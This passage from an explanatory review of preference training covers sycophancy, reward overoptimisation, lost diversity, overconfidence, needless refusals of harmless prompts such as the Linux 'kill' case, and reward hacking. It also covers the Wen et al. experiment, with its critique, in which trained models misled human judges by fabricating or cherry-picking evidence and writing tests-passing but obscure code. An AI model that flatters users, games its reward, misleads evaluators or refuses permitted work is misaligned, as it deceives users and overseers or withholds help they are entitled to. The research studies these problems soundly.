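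Sycophancy rose overall even though the reward favoured corrections on most prompts. The factor $p(1-p)$ may explain this, because the reward changes behaviour little on prompts where the model already rarely agrees with the user. Suppose the model agrees half the time on 35% of prompts, where agreement scores 0.2 points higher, and only 5% of the time on the other 65%, where it scores 0.2 points lower. With $\beta = 5$, agreement rises from 50% to 73% on the first set of prompts and falls from 5% to 2% on the rest. Over all prompts it rises from 21% to 27%.

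These experiments support the predicted direction of change but don't test its size. The theory requires replies that a reference model would write without instructions to agree or correct. The scored replies came from a model given such instructions, so they may differ. Most of the evidence about optimisation comes from best-of-$N$, and the trained model provides only one comparison.

### The smallest correction

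If the source of the problem is the raters' preferences, developers often can't remove it. Shapira and colleagues therefore asked for the smallest change to training that would stop sycophancy from rising. Among all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model, they looked for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. There is exactly one such policy, and developers would get it by subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief:

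$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

In the first example, where endorsements score 0.2 points higher, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the share of endorsements stays at 30%. The penalty is the same for every endorsement, so training still favours better-written endorsements and corrections over worse ones of the same kind. In the example with a few very high scores, $\beta = 1$ requires no penalty, but $\beta = 2$ requires one of about 0.53. A penalty chosen for one level of optimisation pressure may be too small for another.

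The penalty differs from prompt to prompt, and calculating it on a large scale would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a version with a single $\lambda$ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version keeps sycophancy from rising on average, though it may still rise on some prompts. In earlier experiments, other researchers found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. Nobody has yet measured whether the smallest correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than cruder penalties do.

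Any such penalty needs a detector that can tell when a response endorses a false belief. People often endorse things by what they emphasise or leave out, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also keeps only one trait from shifting, so designers would need a separate detector and penalty for each of the others.

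### Differences between the ideal and real training

The results so far assume a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, a policy that can assign any probabilities to its responses, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training meets none of these conditions, and that errors in a reward model could change the predicted effects.

Bai and colleagues used a very weak penalty, with $\beta = 1000$. At the exact optimum, an answer scoring 0.2 points higher than another would have its relative probability multiplied by $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits. The policy would give almost nothing but the highest-scoring answers, including any gibberish that happened to score well. In practice, the length of training probably limits the change far more than such a weak penalty does, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than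 to where training ends.

Real algorithms also learn only from the responses the policy produces. If a trait appears in one response in a million, a run that samples 100,000 responses will probably contain no examples of it, so the reward on that trait has no direct effect. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. The formula doesn't capture this because it treats each prompt separately.

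Researchers therefore need ways to measure why a trait becomes more or less common during a training run. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces a framework for doing so, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and his colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and misaligned behaviour in AI models, developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantitatively describes the training pressures behind these changes, and the team verified it empirically across different reinforcement learning pipelines. They argue that most discussion of how traits change in training still relies on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give researchers common ground for testing them. If developers knew which pressure was making a misaligned trait more common, they could change that pressure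 directly.

### Overoptimisation

Sycophancy can grow even when the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly. When the reward model gets those preferences wrong, training too hard on its score can cause a different problem, called overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns high scores on new prompts too, but the scores no longer measure what the designers care about. His examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare words that raise the score because of quirks in the reward model. The general idea, often summarised as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart.

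The classic measurements come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of many training runs would cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, smaller proxy reward models trained on those labels, and the policy was then optimised against a proxy while the gold model kept track of its true quality. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

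$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\ln d).$$

The constants depend on the reward model. In both curves, the gold score first rises because the proxy scores ordinary answers mostly correctly. It then peaks and falls, although the proxy score continues to rise. For best-of-$N$, the peak is at $d = a/2b$.

Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further than best-of-$N$ does. The KL divergence of best-of-$N$ from the original policy is at most $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for $N = 16$. Best-of-$N$ would need more than $10^{43}$ samples per prompt to reach a divergence of 100, but a training run can reach that divergence by adjusting the network's weights.

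In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with small open models. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy's score kept rising. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, the level expected by chance.

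In these experiments the gold model is correct by definition, so researchers can measure overoptimisation exactly but can't use the results to find biases in the gold model itself. If the gold model gave flattery higher scores, a more flattering policy would count as an improvement.

### Objective mismatch

More broadly, the stages of RLHF optimise different things, a problem that Lambert and Calandra (2023) call objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling*. The reward model is trained to agree with labellers, and the policy is trained to get high scores from the reward model. Developers then judge the finished model with other tests, which may have little to do with what users will ask of it. The method doesn't guarantee that progress at one stage brings progress at the next, though people tend to assume it does.

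The weakest assumption is probably that a reward model that predicts human choices well is also a good target for optimisation. When Lambert and Calandra wrote, reward models typically agreed with held-out human choices 60–75% of the time. That figure is an average over answers from earlier models, so it provides little evidence of how accurate a reward model is on the unusual answers a policy produces when trained to score highly. Two reward models with the same accuracy could also make errors on very different answers.

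A second assumption is that training is going well as long as the reward is rising. Lambert and Calandra note that developers of large models often use extra computing power to find stable runs with steadily increasing reward, and that this search makes a mismatch more likely. They recommend studying one link at a time, for example by changing the reward model while keeping the evaluations fixed.

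In one well-known case, Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert and Calandra presented this as an example of mismatch. But in his later textbook, Lambert says it is inaccurate to blame the training method for such refusals, because the developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and usefulness, and system prompts also played a part. He recommends changing the training data.

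### What a KL penalty can prevent

A KL penalty works best against strange behaviour. If the reference model produces a certain kind of gibberish once in $10^{20}$ responses, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of at least 46. With $\beta = 5$ the penalty is at least 9.2 points of reward, so the gibberish would need a very high score to make up for it. With $\beta = 100$ the minimum penalty is 0.46 points, and with $\beta = 1000$ it is less than 0.05.

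The results of Ono and colleagues are consistent with this. With a coefficient of 0.001 ($\beta = 1000$ in the convention used here), the gold score collapsed under both ordinary reinforcement learning and their improved method. Coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01 were large enough for their method to work, but ordinary training still overoptimised at 0.01.

The penalty does much less to prevent changes among ordinary responses. Raising the share of sycophantic answers from 30% to 76% requires a KL divergence of only 0.45, whereas the summarising model did best at a divergence of about 100. A penalty strong enough to prevent that increase would also keep the model from learning most of what the designers wanted to teach.

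The penalty also restrains good and bad changes alike. In the ideal case, changing its strength, $\beta$, only moves the policy along a single path from the reference model towards the highest-scoring answers. A stronger penalty stops the policy earlier on that path, which helps if quality rises and then falls. If the reward model favours agreement from the start, sycophancy also grows from the start, and a stronger penalty only limits the increase. To send the policy in a different direction, developers have to change the reward or the way training uses it.

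### Recent methods against overoptimisation

Several methods reduce the influence of scores that are likely to be wrong. One trains an ensemble of reward models and lowers the score of any response the models rate differently. This fails when all the models make the same error, a serious weakness because many reward models share biases about length, expressions of doubt and flattery.

Ono and colleagues use only one reward model and look at how fragile each of its judgements is. In the algorithm they build on, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the difference between an answer's score and the group's average is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training reinforces an answer that it should discourage. For each answer, they calculate how much the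 weights of the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage of answer $j$, $h_j$ is the list of numbers the reward model uses to represent it, and $\bar h$ is the average of $h_j$ over the group. $\Delta_j$ is small when an answer scores just above average but its representation is very different from the others, because a small error in the weights could then put its score below average. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. With $\epsilon = 0.04$, an answer with a $\Delta_j$ of 0.25 keeps 84% of its influence, one with a $\Delta_j$ of 0.05 keeps 20%, and one with a $\Delta_j$ below 0.04 has its influence reversed.

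The experiments compared SignCert-PO with ordinary reinforcement learning and with three methods from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's answer over a reference answer written by a person. The last two columns come from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
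|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of reward models (UWO, 2024) | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Pessimistic scores from one reward model (AdvPO, 2024) | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Modified reward model training (BSPO, 2025) | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| SignCert-PO (2026) | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

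On the general instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning left both models worse than after supervised fine-tuning. SignCert-PO avoided this, but the 3-billion-parameter model gained only three percentage points over supervised fine-tuning alone. On summaries, SignCert-PO helped the smallest model greatly but made little difference to a 3-billion-parameter one, which reached 91.2% compared with 89.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its advantage was also greatest when the proxy had little preference data, probably because larger proxies with more data make fewer errors to correct.

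Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by checking results against the gold model, which real developers don't have. The comparison between methods is fair, but it probably makes all of them look better than they would in practice. SignCert-PO also does nothing about errors that the reward model makes with high confidence, such as scoring agreeable answers too highly.

Another approach accepts that some bad behaviour will earn a high reward and tries to control where the network stores it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Developers can use an automatic monitor to detect such cheating and penalise it. But cheating that the monitor misses still earns the full score, so training makes it more common,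 as the covariance formula would predict for any trait that goes with the final score.

When the monitor detects cheating, the GRAFT method leaves the score unchanged but confines the resulting updates to a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove after training. In experiments, removing these parameters could prevent reward hacking, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments covered only small models, simple monitors and tasks that a model can cheat at, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a trait like sycophancy, which the raters themselves may reward in preference training.

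## Side effects measured after preference training

Training a model to earn high scores can change how sycophantic it is. Researchers have also measured less varied answers, overconfidence, needless refusals, longer replies, wrong answers that people find more convincing, and some unplanned benefits. The most useful studies compare a model before and after each stage of training, because supervised fine-tuning sometimes causes changes that people attribute to reinforcement learning.

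### Better generalisation and less variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of using Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model: supervised fine-tuning alone, supervised fine-tuning plus best-of-16 selection with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model.

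Researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, ranked best-of-16 first, reinforcement learning second and supervised fine-tuning last on both kinds of text. All three methods lost about as much quality on news articles, so reinforcement learning produced better summaries than supervised fine-tuning but didn't make the model more robust. Among models trained to follow general instructions, reinforcement learning ranked first. Its quality fell much less than that of supervised fine-tuning on the least familiar prompts, which asked for several steps in a row.

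The summaries also became less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After reinforcement learning, the 16 summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning, although they contradicted one another about as often. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This did not happen with best-of-16, which used the same kind of reward model, so the reward model can't fully explain it.

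When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, both the quality of answers and the variety of answers to each prompt fell. The fall in quality was expected, but in theory a stronger penalty should preserve variety. They didn't find a meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models. This may be because their measures suit short texts, and models trained by reinforcement learning tend to write longer answers.

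### The stages at which variety disappears

Developers now usually train in more stages than Kirk and colleagues studied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage. Its Think version reasons at length before answering, and its Instruct version answers directly. Both were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Other versions went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

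The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning among 16 answers to the same prompt. Each figure is an average over 15 tasks, given as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

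Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million examples from only two teacher models, which probably explains why it lost so much so early. The Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned checkpoint and regained some variety by training on outputs from a wider range of models. But those models included GPT-4, which had gone through RLHF, so supervised fine-tuning may pass on the effects of another developer's preference training.

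Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on simple programming problems. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which found that preference-tuned models keep more variety among high-quality answers. In story writing, the final Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the pretrained model's variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

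Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, also found the biggest change at supervised fine-tuning. He asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", then tested how often open models gave the most common answer after each training stage. For a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the share rose from 23% to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and was 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. Part of the first jump came from learning to answer questions at all. The pretrained model already ranked the most common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, and supervised fine-tuning left that figure unchanged, so training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it already favoured.

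### Raters' taste for typical answers

Preference training can strengthen this tendency because people like text that is familiar and easy to process, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They compared the probabilities a pretrained model assigned to the answers in 6,874 pairs that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. This doesn't prove that they preferred it for being typical, since typical answers may also be clearer, for example.

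If the score contains a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for typicality on top of an answer's true quality $r_{\text{true}}$, the exact solution to the training objective becomes

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\,e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}.$$

Suppose a model knows five equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 5$, training squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the most common joke's share rises to 62%. With $\beta = 20$, it rises to 94%. The study estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.6, but it used the average probability per word fragment instead of the probability of the whole answer, so that estimate can't be used directly in the formula.

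As with sycophancy, even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms. If raters slightly prefer one, the optimal policy would use it nearly all the time.

Much of the original variety survives inside the model, and a different prompt can bring some of it back. *Verbalized Sampling* asks for five jokes together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, and recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety. Asking for something unusual works less well. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

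### Similar answers from different models

Switching to another model may not give users more variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. On their scale, randomly paired answers to different requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

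*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that these figures exaggerate the effect, because answers to the same request naturally resemble each other more than answers to unrelated ones. Even among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but the original study had no human answers for comparison.

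Parikh asked models for one-word answers, which avoids the problem of measuring similarity, and compared them with published data on people. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree but only 31% of people's first answers. Across 20 categories, the most common answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among people. The comparison is imperfect because the people were mostly American undergraduates around 2004 who had listed as many examples as they could, but a broader group would probably have given even more varied answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports similar convergence among 23 models in most of the 13 languages tested.

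Newer models' answers don't always converge further with those of other models. Parikh measured in bits how rare each model's answers were among the other models, with each extra bit meaning the answers are half as likely. OpenAI's models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest of any model, but rose to 1.98 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reason for this reversal is unclear, and some other recent Claude models stayed close to the minimum.

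### Losing the ability to take another view

A narrow default matters less if users can get different behaviour by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether they can. They used everyday dilemmas in which opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, favour different actions. They trained models towards one side with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF, using preference data built to favour that side.

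As training went on, the models chose the trained side more often, even on new topics. They also became worse at taking the opposite side when explicitly prompted to. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this decline larger. The models rarely refused the instruction. In most failures, they could no longer identify which of the two answers expressed the requested view.

Further training on questions solely about which answer matched which view restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the new default. Commercial developers train on many objectives at once, so their models are less likely to suffer such a severe loss. Still, the experiment shows that preference training can damage an ability as well as shift a default.

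Supervised fine-tuning can also increase variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers could be more or less varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset. Additional fine-tuning brought their variety closer to the target in both cases.

### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second. Its expected calibration error, the average of these gaps weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 12.5 points.

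OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on multiple-choice questions from an academic test. Confidence was the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. The error was 0.7 percentage points for the pretrained model and 7.4 after RLHF.

The sharpening that reduces variety would also produce overconfidence. Suppose a pretrained model choosing between two answers gives its preferred one a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. If training squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, the model's confidence rises to 84%, but it is still right only 70% of the time. Developers can reverse this by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, and a temperature of 2 exactly undoes the squaring. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic found that a temperature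 of 2.5 largely restored the calibration of a model trained with RLHF, which suggests that the model had kept most of its information about how likely its answers were to be right.

Most users see a model's answer but not its internal probabilities. In 2023 Katherine Tian and her colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence in words or numbers. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the internal probabilities, often with about half the error. But a model may not express uncertainty unless asked, especially if its reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, as the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did.

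### More convincing wrong answers

People may also become worse at spotting a model's mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five recruits had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run their own tests.

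The team trained each reading model against one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes on chatbot answers. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate people's quick checks.

Training made people approve of answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often but barely improved the answers. The table shows how often people misjudged an answer and how often they accepted a wrong one.

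| Task and reward | Misjudged, before | Misjudged, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward model, people did worse than chance. The trained models made up evidence from the story or chose it selectively. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

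Later work has cast serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task had never seen the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. The model in training saw only short extracts, and about 86–88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

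Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both models. They also used a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to the shortened stories, accuracy remained close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

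The critics didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain with the other reward model. In the programming task, they found that the training code cut off about a third of the prompts, but they doubted this explained most of the effect. Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, arguing that shortened inputs are common in practice and that they had withheld the stories to represent people who don't have time to check long documents.

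In the reading task, the human error rates come from a model that usually didn't have enough of the text to determine the right answer and a reward model that couldn't check it. They are good evidence about training on tasks that nobody can verify. When both models had the full text, training with a reward model built from general votes made the answers more accurate, even though that reward model had not been trained for reading comprehension.

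### Refusal of harmless requests

Llama 2's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process was one of many such mistakes. In 2023 Paul Röttger and his colleagues created XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without it. The system prompt caused more than half of these refusals. The rest came from training, which included both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

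Preference data can make a model refuse too often when labellers reward any refusal as safe. Anthropic developed *Constitutional AI* partly because its earlier assistant had learned to evade difficult questions, and it trained its new assistant to explain its objections instead. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5 to reward safe and helpful answers, instead of teaching the model to either comply fully or refuse. This lets the model give a partial answer to a doubtful request.

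### Length and formatting

Answers often grow longer during reinforcement learning because reward models tend to favour length. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and his colleagues found that, in three settings, most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a simple reward for length, they reproduced most of the gains over supervised fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues list one of these models as a case of reward hacking, because its answers became longer but worse.

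Developers who compete for people's votes have a similar incentive to add formatting. In April 2025 Meta entered the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes between pairs of answers, with a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preferences. Its answers were long and full of emoji, and it came second. The version Meta released to the public gave plainer answers and ranked 32nd. Some developers have since curated their preference data to stop rewarding length, though this can make answers too short.

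### Unplanned benefits

Preference training can reinforce useful traits that go with high scores, as well as sycophancy. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These gains were partly intended, since the labellers' instructions mentioned truthfulness. They also include the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

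Preference training sometimes improved skills that the preference data didn't target. Bai and colleagues trained models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless in conversation. Smaller models then did worse on standard language tests, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked examples. The same training also improved the programming scores of models that had already been fine-tuned on Python code.

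## How one score changes the network

A reward model gives each answer one number, but the answer may contain hundreds of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Training uses a calculation called the policy gradient to turn that number into changes to billions of weights. The calculation does not identify which part of the answer earned the score.

### The policy gradient

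The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of such a quantity is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases it fastest. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

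$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[A(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $A(x,y)$ is the answer's advantage over other answers to the same prompt. The same $A$ multiplies the term for every token, so a positive advantage makes every token in the answer more probable in its context, and a negative one makes them all less probable.

The update affects some tokens more than others. Just before the network computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score. The update changes the raw score of a token with probability $p$ by an amount proportional to $A(1-p)$. This is $0.01A$ for a token that had a probability of 99% and $0.9A$ for one that had 10%. Training therefore hardly changes routine words and acts mostly on choices that could have gone another way, including the decision to correct a user's mistake but also any odd turn of phrase.

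OpenAI trained InstructGPT with an algorithm called PPO, which adds a second network that predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. A token gets more credit if the predicted score rises after it. This can help, but the second network has to learn from the same whole-answer scores. Many developers now leave out the second network and compare answers in groups, an approach that DeepSeek introduced as GRPO.

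### A group of four answers

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about the Great Wall. Two correct the mistake and score 1, and two accept it and score 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

One of the two good answers happens to open with "Fun fact:". The update reinforces those words with the same multiplier as the correction. Because the network uses the same weights for every prompt, "Fun fact:" may also become a little more likely in answers about tax law.

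Other groups can undo this. Suppose that 10% of good answers and 10% of bad answers open with "Fun fact:". Each appearance counts as a push of +1 in a good answer and −1 in a bad one, so the average push is zero. Chance still leaves a net push in one direction or the other, typically about $0.6\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ groups. If the phrase instead opens 12% of good answers and 8% of bad ones, the net push grows by an average of 0.08 per group.

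| Groups | Phrase unrelated to the score, typical net push | Phrase slightly related to the score, average net push |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 in either direction | +8 |
| 1,000 | 19 in either direction | +80 |
| 10,000 | 60 in either direction | +800 |

Chance can easily hide the difference between the two cases after 100 groups, but not after 10,000. The average push is proportional to the covariance between the advantage and the phrase, so training on samples follows much the same rule as the ideal solution Shapira and colleagues analysed, with noise added.

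The table assumes that the phrase stays about as common as it was at the start. In a real run, a quirk that happens to be reinforced early appears in more answers, so later random changes to its frequency are larger. Only the KL penalty pulls it back toward its starting frequency.

When the scores come from a reward model, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences. Scores of 1.21, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.19 produce advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A gap of 0.02 points, which may be only error in the reward model, then has more influence than the difference between right and wrong in the first example. Some developers avoid this by subtracting the average without dividing. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

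### The information in an episode

An episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and co-authors, Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates how much a model can learn from one episode. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from every token of an example answer, so longer examples provide more information. In reinforcement learning, it learns through the advantage, which provides roughly the same number of bits however long the answer is. With answers of several thousand tokens, the model therefore absorbs about a thousand times less information per token than in supervised fine-tuning.

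The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each and a reward for correct ones. At one bit per answer, the whole run supplied 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. To test whether a very small change to the network could hold what it had learned, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices. The smallest version has about 3 million adjustable numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights, but it reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the smaller versions fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

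A right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit of information. If the model already solves a problem 90% of the time, learning whether one more answer was right provides only 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it provides 0.08. The limit depends on how developers give rewards. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that a separate reward for each token would let the information grow with the length of the answer, as it does in supervised fine-tuning.

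A reward model's score can take many values, so it may provide more than one bit per answer, but those bits describe the reward model. If its developers fitted it to 50,000 comparisons, the policy can't get more than 50,000 bits about the labellers' choices from it, even over millions of episodes. Anything else the policy learns from the scores comes from the reward model's pretraining or its errors.

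Reinforcement learning can make large or poorly aimed changes even though these numbers are small. One bit is enough to select between two behaviours that a model already has, and the selection may affect every answer it gives. The limit also applies only to what the policy learns from the score. Each update also depends on which answers the policy happened to generate, and this randomness can move the weights a long way without teaching the model anything about the task.

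The argument does suggest that reinforcement learning relies heavily on what the network can already do. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a common but stronger conclusion, that such training can only bring out behaviour already in the pretrained model. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that this is too strong. In its experiments on reasoning, reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy by matching problems to strategies the model had already learned. It also improved individual strategies, but only when the training problems were hard enough. Preference training probably selects among existing behaviours more often than it improves them, since most pretrained models can already be polite, blunt, flattering or cautious.

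### Changed weights and rounding

If reinforcement learning conveys so little, it might leave most of the network unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after training. They found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. They defined reinforcement learning broadly, including both DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from automatic checks and kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged, and models trained with DPO and similar methods, which learn from fixed comparisons.

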